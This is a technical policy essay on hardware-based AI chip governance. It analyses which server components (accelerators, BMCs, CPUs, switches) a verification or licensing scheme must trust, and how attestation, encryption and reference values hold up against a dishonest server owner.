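# Which Server Components a Chip Governance Scheme Must Trust

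## The parts of an AI server and what it means to trust one

Chip governance is a family of proposals for checking or enforcing rules about artificial intelligence through the hardware that runs it. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips (such as graphics processing units, or GPUs) that do most of the computation. Few companies can make accelerators, and they can't be copied like software, so governments have come to treat them as a point of control. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones since October 2022. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites analysts who estimate that over a million deliberately downgraded chips from NVIDIA, the leading designer of accelerators, have since reached China through gray markets. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require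 advanced chips to carry security mechanisms before export, which could include periodic location checks.

Four tasks recur in the proposals, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a version of each. The verifier is the regulator, treaty body or vendor that checks the evidence.

- Inventory and location: the verifier confirms which chips exist, who holds them and roughly where they are.
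- Licensing: an accelerator works normally only while it holds a valid permission, which some authority must renew.
- Limits on cluster size: the hardware restricts how many accelerators can exchange data at high speed, because training the largest models depends on such exchange.
- Claims about workloads: a developer shows how much computation a training run used, which data went into it, or that a safety test took place, without handing over the model.

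*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a licensing scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. Another proposal would keep communication outside an authorised group of chips below one gigabyte per second.

All of this puts demands on the accelerator, but it sits in a server with dozens of other parts, many of them programmable. A governance scheme has to specify which of those parts it relies on.

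### One request through an eight-accelerator server

Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot running on a DGX B200, a server NVIDIA builds around eight of its B200 accelerators. The question enters the machine through a network card. One of two CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run the operating system, places the text in main memory. The driver, the software that controls the accelerators, then sends the text to them over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between a CPU and other devices. Servers of this kind contain PCIe switches, which route traffic among devices, and retimers, which regenerate the electrical signal on long connections.

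The data then enters an accelerator package, the sealed unit that holds the accelerator die and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Large models often need more memory than one package has, so the eight accelerators each compute a share and exchange intermediate results over the GPU fabric, the fast links and switches that join them. NVIDIA calls its links NVLink and its switches NVSwitch. If the model spans several servers, a separate set of network cards carries the intermediate results between them. The answer leaves the server through the CPU and the network card.

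Several other parts never touch the question but control the conditions under which everything else runs. The most powerful is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that operators use to manage the server remotely. It has its own memory and network connection, and on the DGX B200 it stays available even when too few power supplies work for the server to boot. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that a technician logged in to a BMC can use the server as if sitting at its keyboard, turn it on or off, and update firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs a hardware component. They warn that the effects could be "catastrophic" if the wrong person gained this access. When confidential mode is on, the accelerators they describe block the BMC's routes to customer data.

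Programmable logic chips handle board-level jobs such as controlling the order in which parts receive power. Flash memory holds the firmware that parts load at start-up. Power and clock supplies provide the voltage and timing that every circuit depends on.

The table lists these parts and what each could do if it were dishonest. A part is "dishonest" if it runs altered firmware or contains altered circuitry, whoever altered it. The last column is mostly inferred from each part's position in the server, because NVIDIA's manuals list the parts but don't cover what a compromised one could do.

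| Part | In the DGX B200 | What a dishonest one could do |
|---|---|---|
| Network cards | 8 for the cluster, 2 for storage and management | Copy, alter or drop unprotected traffic; forward a verifier's message to another machine |
| CPUs and main memory | 2 CPUs, 2 TB of memory | Give the accelerators different work from what the owner declared; read unencrypted data |
| PCIe switches and retimers | 2 switches; retimers on both the motherboard and GPU trays | Read or change unencrypted data on its way to a device |
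| Accelerator packages | 8, with 180 GB of memory each | Run a forbidden computation and sign a false report about it |
| GPU fabric | 2 NVSwitch chips | Copy or alter unencrypted traffic between accelerators; misreport which ones are connected |
| BMC | 1, with its own network port | Load old or altered firmware into parts that accept it; cut power; misreport the inventory |
| Programmable logic | On both the motherboard and GPU trays | Hold a part in reset, or restart it at a chosen moment |
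| Firmware flash | Beside the chips it serves | Supply old or altered code at the next start |
| Power and clock supplies | 6 power supplies, plus regulators and clock chips on the boards | Shut a part down, or disturb a security check while it runs |
| Separate security chips | External roots of trust and a trusted platform module (TPM) | Vouch for firmware that nobody approved |

These parts come from several companies. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, from July 2026, covers firmware for components from NVIDIA, Broadcom, Astera Labs, Intel, Samsung, Micron, Kioxia, Delta and LiteOn. Even the power supplies and drives have firmware. The layout also changes between generations. In the newer DGX B300, NVIDIA moved the cluster network cards into the GPU tray, connected them directly to the accelerators, and put the BMC on a replaceable module. A list of trusted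 parts written for one generation may therefore be wrong for the next.

### The terms

A scheme's trusted computing base is every part that would break the scheme's guarantee if it failed or gave false information. "Trusted" here means that the scheme depends on the part. If a licensing scheme fails whenever the BMC misbehaves, the BMC belongs to its trusted computing base, even if the BMC's security is poor. A part can belong to the base for one task but not for another.

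Every such base rests on a root of trust, a small part of the chip that holds a secret key set at manufacture. All the chip's other security checks depend on the root, and nothing inside the chip checks it. *Hardware-Enabled Security for Server Platforms* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2020) explains that keeping the root small leaves fewer modules that people must accept without proof. The US standards agency NIST later replaced this draft with its report IR 8320.

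Two checks build on the root. The first is secure boot, which lets a chip run only firmware signed by an approved party when it starts up. On NVIDIA's accelerators that party is NVIDIA, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verifier who distrusts the vendor might be able to take over approval. An outsider learns nothing from secure boot alone, so the second check is attestation, in which a component signs a statement of its identity and the firmware it loaded.

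An attestation describes firmware by its measurement, which is a cryptographic hash. A fixed procedure computes this short string from the whole firmware file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. The verifier compares the measurement with a reference value, the known-good measurement for that firmware version. Somebody has to supply the reference value, because without it the attestation shows only that some firmware ran.

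A small example shows how the pieces fit. A verifier picks a random number, say 48213, and sends it to an accelerator. The accelerator's root of trust has recorded the measurement of its firmware, which for brevity we can write as a91f. It sends back its identity, the measurement and the number, together with a signature over all three:

signature = Sign(secret key; identity, a91f, 48213)

The verifier uses the matching public key, which the manufacturer has certified, to check that the signature is genuine, that the number is the one just sent, and that a91f equals the reference value. If the owner resends yesterday's answer, the check fails because the signature covers yesterday's number. If the owner has modified the firmware, the measurement will differ from the reference value; it might be 03c7, for example. The owner cannot change the number or the measurement afterwards, because any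 edit invalidates the signature and only the chip has the key needed to make a new one.

A valid answer shows only that a chip with that key took part and that its root of trust recorded a91f. It does not show what firmware the CPU, the BMC and the network card are running, or where the chip is, since the owner can forward the number to a chip in another country and pass the answer back. If the owner has extracted the secret key, the answer shows nothing. A printed serial number is weaker still because anyone can copy it, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) bases chip identity on a private key or on a physical fingerprint, meaning tiny manufacturing variations that differ from chip to chip.

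Attestation covers what a part is but doesn't protect the messages it sends. Authenticated encryption hides the content of those messages and lets the receiver detect any change. NVIDIA's accelerators use a standard method called AES-GCM, in which the sender attaches a tag computed from the encrypted message and a shared key. The receiver computes the tag again, and decryption fails if the two tags differ. Both ends also count messages, so a recorded message sent a second time fails too. The driver and the accelerator agree on the key using SPDM, the industry protocol by which components authenticate themselves, report measurements and set up keys.

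Authenticated encryption between two endpoints is called end-to-end encryption. The parts in between cannot read the data or alter it without detection, so they are outside the trusted computing base for secrecy and integrity. They can still delay or block the data.

### The owner as adversary

Most of this machinery comes from confidential computing, which means running a workload in a hardware-isolated, attested environment (a trusted execution environment, or TEE) that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. A hospital, for example, might rent cloud servers to analyse patient records and want assurance that the cloud company's staff cannot look at them. The customer still has to trust the operator to some extent. Nertney and Mandakolathur count software attacks and basic physical ones, such as a probe on the PCIe connection, among the threats NVIDIA defends against, but they place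 "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service out of scope. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) says that users of today's TEEs have to trust that people with physical access will not attack them. That assumption is often reasonable when the operator is a cloud company with a reputation to lose.

In chip governance, the suspect is the server's owner, who holds the machine for years, controls the building, chooses most of the software and may open the machine. The owner need not be a hostile government. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses "adversary" for anyone trying to get around a mechanism, including a company evading regulation. It also warns that commercial versions of these security features are not typically designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

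The change of adversary matters even without physical tampering. In the hospital's case, the encrypted link to the accelerator starts in a virtual machine that the hospital controls, so the encryption shuts the operator out. When an AI company runs its own models on its own servers, the company is the adversary. The link starts in software it wrote, so encryption hides nothing from the company. Encryption may still prevent tampering by components along the link, but the verifier has no reason to believe what the CPU end sends.

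Denial of service also has to be treated differently. A cloud customer will complain to the provider if a machine stops responding, but an owner hiding chips from an inventory may want them to stop responding, so a scheme needs a rule for missing answers. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can presume that a party refusing to cooperate has broken the rules. Missing answers are a smaller problem with licensing, since a chip that never receives a renewal eventually stops working normally, provided its internal check still works.

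Designers must decide how capable an owner to plan for. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) plans mainly for a project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock chips covertly and at scale, meaning 10,000 or more. Its more ambitious goal is to withstand a state that does so openly. Ansari sorts opponents into three tiers. Commercial firms would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence logic. Well-funded groups outside government could physically attack selected chips with commercially available equipment. States have semiconductor laboratories that can alter or reverse-engineer a chip, but Ansari doubts that even they could do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture.

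Ansari therefore concludes that protection need not be perfect. It should make cheating cost more than compliance for firms and private groups, and leave evidence that inspectors can find if states cheat. That seems the right standard for rules about large clusters, where a few defeated chips do little damage. That standard would not help if defeating one chip revealed a secret or a method that worked on all of them.

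Owners also fear that a mechanism able to block forbidden computations might block lawful ones, and that a device that reads traffic to check it could leak trade secrets. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore makes protecting against such abuse a security goal, alongside preventing unauthorised use.

There are three approaches to choosing which parts to trust. The first relies only on the accelerator and its root of trust, and encrypts everything that leaves the package. The second requires every component on the board to prove its identity and firmware, much as Nertney and Mandakolathur advise cloud operators to attest "all available hardware" before starting confidential work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) develops the third, which relies on a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor separate from the accelerator's main logic. This processor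 sits inside a sealed, tamper-resistant enclosure and checks the accelerator's use against rules.

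## The case for trusting only the accelerator

Every part in a trusted computing base adds a way for the guarantee to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a scheme relies on ten parts, and each independently has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that the owner can exploit. The chance that at least one part has such a flaw is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, against 2% for a scheme that relies on a single part. An accelerator is much more complicated than a retimer, so it probably accounts for more than a tenth of the risk. But a scheme that relies on the whole board has the accelerator's risk plus the risk from all the other parts.

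Encryption makes a small trusted base practical. Nine companies supply updatable firmware for the DGX B200, and a verifier that relies on every part needs a reference value for each version of each part's firmware. If a PCIe switch carries only encrypted data, the verifier doesn't need to know what firmware the switch runs, who made it or whether the owner has replaced it.

An owner can also take an accelerator out of its server and install it on a different board, with another BMC and another CPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, assumes an adversary can unplug the chip and reflash its firmware. A rule enforced inside the accelerator stays with it after a move, but a rule that depends on the original board needs some way to prevent the move.

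### The end-to-end argument

The reasoning predates AI chips. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) asked which jobs a computer network should do itself and which it should leave to the programs at either end. Their main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B. The disk may misread the file, software may miscopy it, the network may lose part of it, and either computer may crash. Engineers could try to make every step reliable, or they could have the program on B read back the finished copy, compute a checksum (a short number that depends on the whole file) and send it to A to compare with the original file's checksum. If the two differ, A sends the file again.

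The final check catches errors wherever they arise, and a careful user needs it no matter how reliable the network is. Making the network more reliable only reduces the number of retries.

Saltzer and colleagues had seen errors go undetected on an MIT network that lacked such a check. The network verified data on each hop between gateways, the computers that joined its parts, and programmers assumed that this made transfers safe. One gateway then began to swap a pair of bytes about once in every million while copying data within its own memory. The network's checks missed these errors because they did not cover data inside the gateway. The swaps damaged some of an operating system's source files before anyone noticed, and the files' owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

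A PCIe switch that decrypted each message and encrypted it again for the next hop would leave the same gap, but a dishonest switch could alter the messages on purpose. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a newer option that encrypts the PCIe traffic itself, and specify that any switch on the route should pass the encrypted traffic through.

Saltzer and colleagues gave three reasons to encrypt data at the endpoints rather than in the network. If the network encrypts the data, users must trust it to manage the keys. The data is also exposed after it reaches the destination computer and before it reaches the program. And the program must still check that the message is authentic. Moors's *A critical review of “End-to-end arguments in system design”* also treats trust as an important criterion for deciding whether a function belongs at the endpoints.

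"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" (1984) also contains an exception that fits chip governance well. It says a network may need to encrypt everything automatically so that a misbehaving user cannot deliberately send out information that should stay inside. In chip governance that user is the owner, so the encryption should not run in software the owner controls, even if that software sits at the end of the link. The encryption endpoint has to be somewhere the owner's software cannot switch it off, and accelerator hardware is an obvious candidate. Saltzer and colleagues thought one key shared by every machine would be enough for this purpose. A shared key would be a bad choice for AI chips, because an owner who extracted it from one chip could read the traffic of all of them.

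### Checks inside the chip

Proposals for on-chip governance put the check in the accelerator. CNAS sketches a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from working unless it confirmed that the chip had valid, current firmware and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence. By requiring current firmware, the module could also force owners to install security patches. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of technical work, much of it on resistance to tampering. RAND's licensing scheme also relies on the accelerator, which slows itself down when its licence expires.

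A licence check shows why this arrangement requires little trust in the rest of the server. Suppose an authority signs a licence that names one accelerator and an expiry date. The licence reaches the accelerator through a network card, a CPU and several PCIe parts, any of which may be dishonest. The accelerator checks the signature with the authority's public key, so none of these components can forge or extend a licence. They can discard the licence, but then the owner can't use the chip.

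*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* takes the idea further by proposing thousands of small security blocks spread through the chip, each of which separately checks for current authorisation. Its authors had earlier proposed a firmware version that used the security hardware chips already have. That version would be quicker to deploy, but it would have a single point of failure that a sophisticated physical attacker could target.

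These designs imply that the check would work even if the rest of the server were compromised. CNAS does not claim that the chip is enough by itself. Its definition of on-chip mechanisms includes "associated hardware", and it also wants a way to track who owns the chips and, where needed, inspections for tampering.

### How NVIDIA shuts out the rest of the server

NVIDIA's commercial confidential computing mode follows much of this reasoning. NVIDIA publishes few details about it, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed how it works by adding monitoring code to the open parts of its software and comparing what they saw with patents and talks. They studied the H100, a chip from the Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell.

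The H100 contains several small processors that handle security. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks other firmware. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the chip and establishes keys with the driver. SEC2 decrypts and verifies incoming material and appears to produce the attestation report. Separate copy engines move data in and out and have their own encryption hardware.

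When the chip starts, permanent code in the FSP checks the FSP's firmware. On some boards, an external security controller also checks it. The driver then places the GSP's firmware in ordinary server memory, where a dishonest host could alter it. The accelerator copies the firmware in and runs it only if NVIDIA's signature is valid.

The driver and the GSP next open an SPDM session. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared secret even if others read every message between them. From that secret they derive 44 keys, with separate keys for commands, error reports and each direction of each copy engine.

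Attestation depends on an identity key that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture. The chip combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive another key, which it uses to sign a report that can hold 64 measurements. The verifier, in this case a program on the CPU, uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate in case a compromised driver supplies a false one. It asks an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA also supplies. User programs can run on the accelerator only after these checks succeed.

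Confidential mode also restricts the access that a server's administrators have to an accelerator. Normally they can read and change its memory and its control registers, the storage locations that hold its settings. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks access to the protected part of memory and to most registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. They found that 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 still returned a value. NVIDIA has not published what all of those registers do, and the researchers asked the company to explain why they need to remain visible.

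User data passes between the CPU and the accelerator through a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that both can reach. The sender encrypts the data with 256-bit AES-GCM and places it in the buffer. The receiver copies it into protected memory, checks it and decrypts it. Anyone who reads the buffer or taps the PCIe connection gets ciphertext.

Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the BMC receives only anonymous information about the card's health. The accelerator also disables JTAG, a standard port for debugging electronics, and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. A reset destroys the session keys.

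### What outside researchers could check

Gu and colleagues identified six paths that data takes between the CPU and the accelerator, and tested what an attacker who controls the host could learn or change on each.

| Data path | What it carries | What a dishonest host could do |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands | Instructions to the GSP, and its replies | Follow the activity from unencrypted labels, and possibly reorder, repeat or drop commands |
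| Driver memory transfers | Blocks of data between the driver and the GSP | Possibly infer the size of a transfer from its timing |
| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | See that a new fault has occurred |
| Unified virtual memory | Data that the system moves automatically between CPU and accelerator memory | See and alter some queue information, although signatures should stop altered commands |
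| Memory scrubbing | Orders to erase accelerator memory, and confirmations | Read the orders, and tamper with the signal that the erasure is complete |
| CUDA | Users' programs, data and model weights | Unknown |

On the first five paths, the researchers reported no way to change a command's contents without detection. The weaknesses were in the information around the contents. Their slides on *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* conclude that NVIDIA's system secures bulk data "but not always the context around it". The researchers reported the findings to NVIDIA's security team, and their recommendations included encrypting the labels on driver commands.

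For governance, the leaks matter less than the possible tampering, because an owner already knows what its server is doing. If a scheme reconstructed a training run from the driver's commands, a host that could repeat or omit some of them might produce a false record.

The gap on CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its accelerators, is more serious. This path carries the program and the data, which are what a developer would make claims about. The software is closed, so the researchers could only observe it from outside. They saw it fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, which suggests that it encrypts these transfers, but they couldn't confirm what it protects or how. They also couldn't inspect the firmware inside the accelerator. It is unclear which part of the accelerator handles attestation, because an NVIDIA talk assigned this to the FSP while the company's patents assign it to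 SEC2. All their tests used one H100 at a time, since their server did not support confidential computing across several.

This is decent evidence that an accelerator can treat most of a server as hostile, but weaker evidence that outsiders can confirm that it does. Whether accelerators are secure enough to be the only trusted component is a different question, and the case for a separate checking processor depends on the answer.

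### From one accelerator to a cluster

Large training runs need many accelerators, so the encryption has to cover the links between them. Hopper leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for performance, while Blackwell encrypts it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, set out a protocol for forming an encrypted cluster. The protocol's endpoints are guarantee processors, so it belongs to the third approach, but the cryptography would work equally well between security processors inside the accelerators.

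Suppose endpoint A needs to send data to endpoints B and C, and B needs to send data to C.

1. The cluster's operator declares who may send to whom, using a unique ID for each endpoint: A to B, A to C, and B to C.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the endpoints it will send to. A's list contains B and C.
3. Each processor obtains the public keys of the endpoints on its list. It can look them up in a local table, or it can ask an outside governance system, which returns the keys with a certificate of approval and may set limits on bandwidth or time.
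4. Each sender generates a random session key for AES-GCM and loads it into the hardware that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. Each sender encrypts its session key with the public key of every approved receiver and sends it to them. A therefore makes one encrypted copy for B and another for C.
6. The receivers decrypt the session keys. They can also check that they have approval to communicate with the senders.
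7. Each receiver loads the approved keys into the hardware that decrypts its incoming data.

A fourth accelerator connected to the same switch would receive only ciphertext. Petrie and Aarne point out that a scheme could use this to limit the number of accelerators in a training run. If the processors had to use the outside governance system in step 3, the authority would also learn the layout of every cluster before work began.

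Each sender uses one key for all its receivers because AI workloads often send the same data to many accelerators at once. With 1,000 endpoints that all talk to one another, this takes 1,000 session keys, whereas a separate key for each pair would take 499,500. But sharing keys is less secure. If A and B both send data to C, an owner who breaks into C obtains both their keys and can read what they send and forge messages that appear to come from them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past traffic with their private keys, which C does not have. That would expose forgeries but would not stop the owner from reading the data.

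Another difficulty is that some network switches do part of the computation on the data they pass along, which they can't do if the data is encrypted. Petrie and Aarne would make such a switch an endpoint with its own guarantee processor. An accelerator-only scheme would have to give up this feature or include the switch in its trusted computing base.

### The die, the package and the CPU

With today's accelerators, this approach must trust the high-bandwidth memory as well as the die that does the computing (a die is a single piece of silicon). The memory sits on separate dies in the same package, and as Gu and colleagues explain, code and data must be in plaintext (unencrypted) in the accelerator's memory while it works on them. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) report in *CloakLM*, which deals with the theft of model weights, that NVIDIA's confidential mode controls which code may read the memory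 but leaves the contents unencrypted. They argue that encrypting the memory would slow each access too much, and the accelerator reads the weights every time it runs the model.

The trust boundary is therefore the package, and the trusted computing base includes everything inside it, including the memory dies and their connections to the processor. NVIDIA's threat model excludes probing those connections, which would require opening the package. Gu and colleagues describe this as difficult and likely to ruin the chip.

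How much it matters that memory sits outside the processor die depends on what the scheme protects. A licence check could keep its key and logic on the die, so the owner would gain little from reading the memory. A record of a training run is more exposed, because an owner who could alter the memory could change the model or the data during the run. Jain and colleagues propose to scatter and shuffle the weights so that a raw copy of the memory is hard to reassemble. Their method depends on the software that runs the model. In chip governance that software belongs to the owner, so the method might help protect the owner against thieves but would give a verifier no assurance.

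The contents of the package may also change. Samsung and other major memory designers are trying to add processors to high-bandwidth memory, according to Petrie and Aarne, who see these processors as a promising place for governance checks. In an accelerator-only scheme, the processors would also be another programmable part that the verifier has to trust.

The bigger reason NVIDIA's current product falls short of accelerator-only trust is that it needs a trusted CPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur specify an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV, which isolate a virtual machine from the rest of the server. The driver runs inside this confidential virtual machine, configures the accelerator and holds the keys for the links to it. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine effectively undermines the accelerator's protection too. They cite a dozen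 studies that found flaws in the Intel and AMD technologies. Some attacks on CPU memory need physical access, which an owner already has.

In governance, the owner controls the virtual machine, so a verifier would have to attest the CPU and all the software in the virtual machine, not just the accelerator, before relying on anything the driver reports. NVIDIA is also tying its accelerators more closely to the CPU. The newer method of PCIe encryption will let the accelerator access the virtual machine's private memory directly, without a bounce buffer. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added the first support for the link encryption and device authentication this requires.

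### What an accelerator-only design would have to change

Judging from these systems, leaving the CPU out of the trusted components would require changing what the accelerator shares its secure session with. NVIDIA's accelerators agree keys with a driver on the host. In a governance scheme, the session should instead run between the accelerator and the verifier's own computer, or between two accelerators, so that the driver would only deliver messages it could not read.

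The accelerator would also have to enforce the rules itself. At present, confidential mode is a setting stored in a memory chip attached to the accelerator, and the server's operator can change it with a management tool and a reset. After attestation, the user of the virtual machine decides whether to release the accelerator for work. A governance scheme cannot leave either choice to the owner. The accelerator's firmware would have to keep the checks on permanently and block normal operation when they fail.

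Verifying claims about workloads would require a larger change. The verifier cannot rely on what the owner's CPU sends, so the accelerator would have to keep its own record of what it received and did. Petrie and Aarne describe a technique in which hardware stores hashes of the accelerator's memory at random moments. The developer later gives an auditor the memory contents that match the hashes, and the code and data that explain how each snapshot led to the next. An accelerator could take these snapshots itself. It could also count its operations with the performance counters that confidential mode currently turns off, if only its own security firmware could read them.

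Accelerators would also have to secure their links to each other without relying on other server components. They would have to agree on keys among themselves, rather than receive them from a driver on the CPU, and encrypt their traffic before it reached a network card. Modern network cards can encrypt data too, but a scheme that used that encryption would have to trust the cards.

Finally, a licence with an expiry date requires a reliable clock, and the server's clock chips are outside the accelerator's package. The accelerator could have its own protected clock that keeps time while the server is off. A licence could instead expire after a fixed number of operations, which the accelerator can count by itself.

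## The case for attesting every component

Encryption stops the other parts of a server from reading an accelerator's data or changing it unnoticed, but not from acting on the accelerator itself. A baseboard management controller (BMC) that cannot read any data from a training run may still be able to restart the accelerators, load different firmware into them, or leave some of them out of an inventory.

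NVIDIA's GB200 rack shows how much control these parts have. Its compute trays hold CPUs, accelerators and network cards, and its switch trays hold the NVSwitch chips that connect accelerators across the rack. NVIDIA's *Compute Tray Firmware Update Process* explains how an administrator can use a tray's BMC to install firmware on the CPUs and accelerators, turn them off, and cut the standby power that runs the BMC. One command from the cluster's management software can update many trays.

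Secure boot limits the damage a compromised BMC can do, because an accelerator runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. But unless the accelerator rejects old versions, the BMC could reinstall a signed one with a flaw that has since been fixed. Some rules also depend on data that must survive a restart. For example, an accelerator that counts its operations for a licence would have to store the count in non-volatile memory.

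A BMC's ordinary reports are weak evidence even when nobody is cheating. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for the DGX B200 notes that the BMC keeps reporting a fan speed of 1,848 revolutions per minute after a technician removes the fan. In rare cases, the BMC also gives wrong firmware versions while the machine starts. A verifier that relied on unsigned readings couldn't distinguish such errors from deception.

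Some of the facts a verifier wants are about the whole system. For example, checking a limit on cluster size requires knowing which accelerators can exchange data. According to NVIDIA's user guide, software on the switch trays of a GB200 rack discovers the connections, programs the routes and divides the accelerators into partitions. Inventories have a similar problem, because eight valid signatures show that at least eight accelerators exist but don't rule out a ninth.

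Intel (2026) similarly argues that, in confidential computing, a GPU "on its own is not a complete TEE" because it relies on a CPU to establish trust in it and manage its data. Intel's verification service therefore combines a signed report from the CPU's isolated virtual machine with reports from up to eight accelerators. Intel sells the CPU technology this requires, but Gu and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from their study of the H100. According to a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the accelerator's report doesn't cover the driver running on the CPU, so the CPU's report must.

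These examples weaken the argument that each attested part adds a way to fail. If a dishonest BMC can break a scheme's guarantee, the BMC is already part of the trusted computing base. Leaving it unattested doesn't remove it from the base and gives the verifier less information about it. The argument for a small base still holds for parts that a redesign could make harmless.

### The GB200 switch tray

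NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes how attestation works across a whole tray.

| Part | Its job in the tray | What its security chip signs |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | Remote management | The BMC's firmware |
| FPGA | Programmable logic | The file that configures the logic |
| CPU | Runs the tray's operating system | UEFI, the firmware that starts the CPU |
| Two NVSwitch chips | Carry traffic between accelerators | The switch firmware |
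| CPU, through a TPM | Same CPU as above | The operating system's boot loaders and some UEFI settings |

The BMC, the FPGA, the CPU and the switches each have an external root of trust, a separate security chip that measures the component's firmware. That firmware is stored in two flash memories, and the root of trust measures both because an owner might otherwise keep an approved copy in one and run an altered copy from the other. The root of trust also measures its own firmware. Each signing key stays inside the chip that uses it, and NVIDIA certifies the matching public key.

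The TPM records how the CPU started. Each stage of the start-up measures the next before running it, and the TPM adds the measurement to one of its registers:

new register value = Hash(old register value, new measurement)

Software that runs later can add to a TPM register but can't restore an earlier value, so a compromised boot loader can't erase the record that it was loaded. The TPM signs the registers when a verifier requests them.

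### Reports that pass through the BMC

A remote verifier doesn't communicate with the switches directly. It can get their reports from the BMC in five steps:

1. The verifier logs in to the BMC and asks which parts can attest. The BMC lists five: its own root of trust and those of the CPU, the FPGA and the two switches.
2. The verifier picks a random number and requests all the measurements for one part, say the first switch.
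3. The BMC forwards the request to that switch's root of trust over SPDM.
4. The root of trust signs the measurements together with the number and returns them.
5. The BMC holds the signed report until the verifier downloads it, along with the certificates needed to check it.

If the first switch runs altered firmware and the BMC is helping to hide it, the BMC can't edit the bad measurement without invalidating the signature. A report saved last month, when the firmware was still approved, would contain the wrong nonce. The BMC could send the second switch's report twice, but both copies would carry the second switch's certificate.

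The only remaining option is to withhold the report. A BMC with compromised firmware can also do no more than that, because a separate chip holds the key that signs the BMC's measurements.

This protection works only if the verifier supplies its own random number. One of NVIDIA's interfaces makes the number optional, and the BMC generates one if the user leaves it out. A dishonest BMC could then return an old report with its old number. The verifier also needs its own list of the parts that should respond. If it relied on the list from step 1, the BMC could list four parts instead of five and leave out the altered switch.

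The scheme's rules would then need to cover missing reports. A verifier could treat a tray as non-compliant until every expected report arrives, with a deadline that allows for ordinary faults. For example, the BMC on a DGX B200 can take ten minutes to start after a power cut. The TPM's report reaches the verifier through the CPU's network ports rather than the BMC, so a BMC that withholds the other reports can't simply discard the TPM's.

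### Gaps in the reference values

NVIDIA publishes signed files of reference values for each type of part in the switch tray. The two switches share one set because they should run the same firmware except briefly during an update. The files exclude anything specific to one chip, such as its serial number, and NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore measurements that have no reference value.

NVIDIA's published reference values leave a large gap around the tray's operating system. NVIDIA (2025) lists eight TPM registers but supplies reference values for only two. One covers the core start-up firmware, and the other covers the secure boot policy and the authority behind it. The register for boot loaders has no reference value. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* explains that the company publishes only values that stay the same across machines and configurations.

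A verifier with only the published values can check which secure boot policy was in force, but not which boot loader ran. None of the eight registers appears to cover the software that sets routes and partitions after the operating system starts. A scheme to limit cluster size would therefore get signed evidence about the switch chips' firmware, but not about the settings that determine which accelerators they connect.

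A verifier could fill part of the gap by starting a tray in an approved configuration and recording the register values itself, though it would then have more values to maintain. It could also require owners to use a standard configuration. Extending measurement to the routing software would take more work, since the settings change as operators move jobs around the rack.

A component's measurements can differ from the expected values even when nobody has cheated. NVIDIA reported that, on some Hopper accelerators, a repair feature that permanently turns off faulty memory channels changed the measurements. Older drivers didn't recognise the change as legitimate, so attestation failed. A regulator that punished every failure would have punished owners for a repair that NVIDIA intended.

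### The compute tray

The nearest public counterpart for the compute tray appears to be NVIDIA's firmware update guide. It describes updates rather than attestation, but its inventory indicates which parts could attest. The inventory for one tray has 33 entries, including four accelerators, two CPUs, two BMCs, two FPGAs, several network cards and five CPLDs, which are small programmable logic chips. Six entries are external roots of trust, one for each BMC, CPU and FPGA. A rack with 72 accelerators needs 18 such trays, for a total of 594 entries, excluding the switch trays.

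The accelerators have their own roots of trust, and NVIDIA has added attestation to its recent network cards. For the GB300, the next version of the rack, NVIDIA's *Appendix B* also lists a TPM as a requirement for the compute tray. Most of the tray's powerful processors therefore have some way to sign a report, but the inventory shows no root of trust for the CPLDs.

### Standards for component identity

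A rack would be hard to verify if every component used a different identity system. Several industry projects try to make component identity more uniform and easier to inspect.

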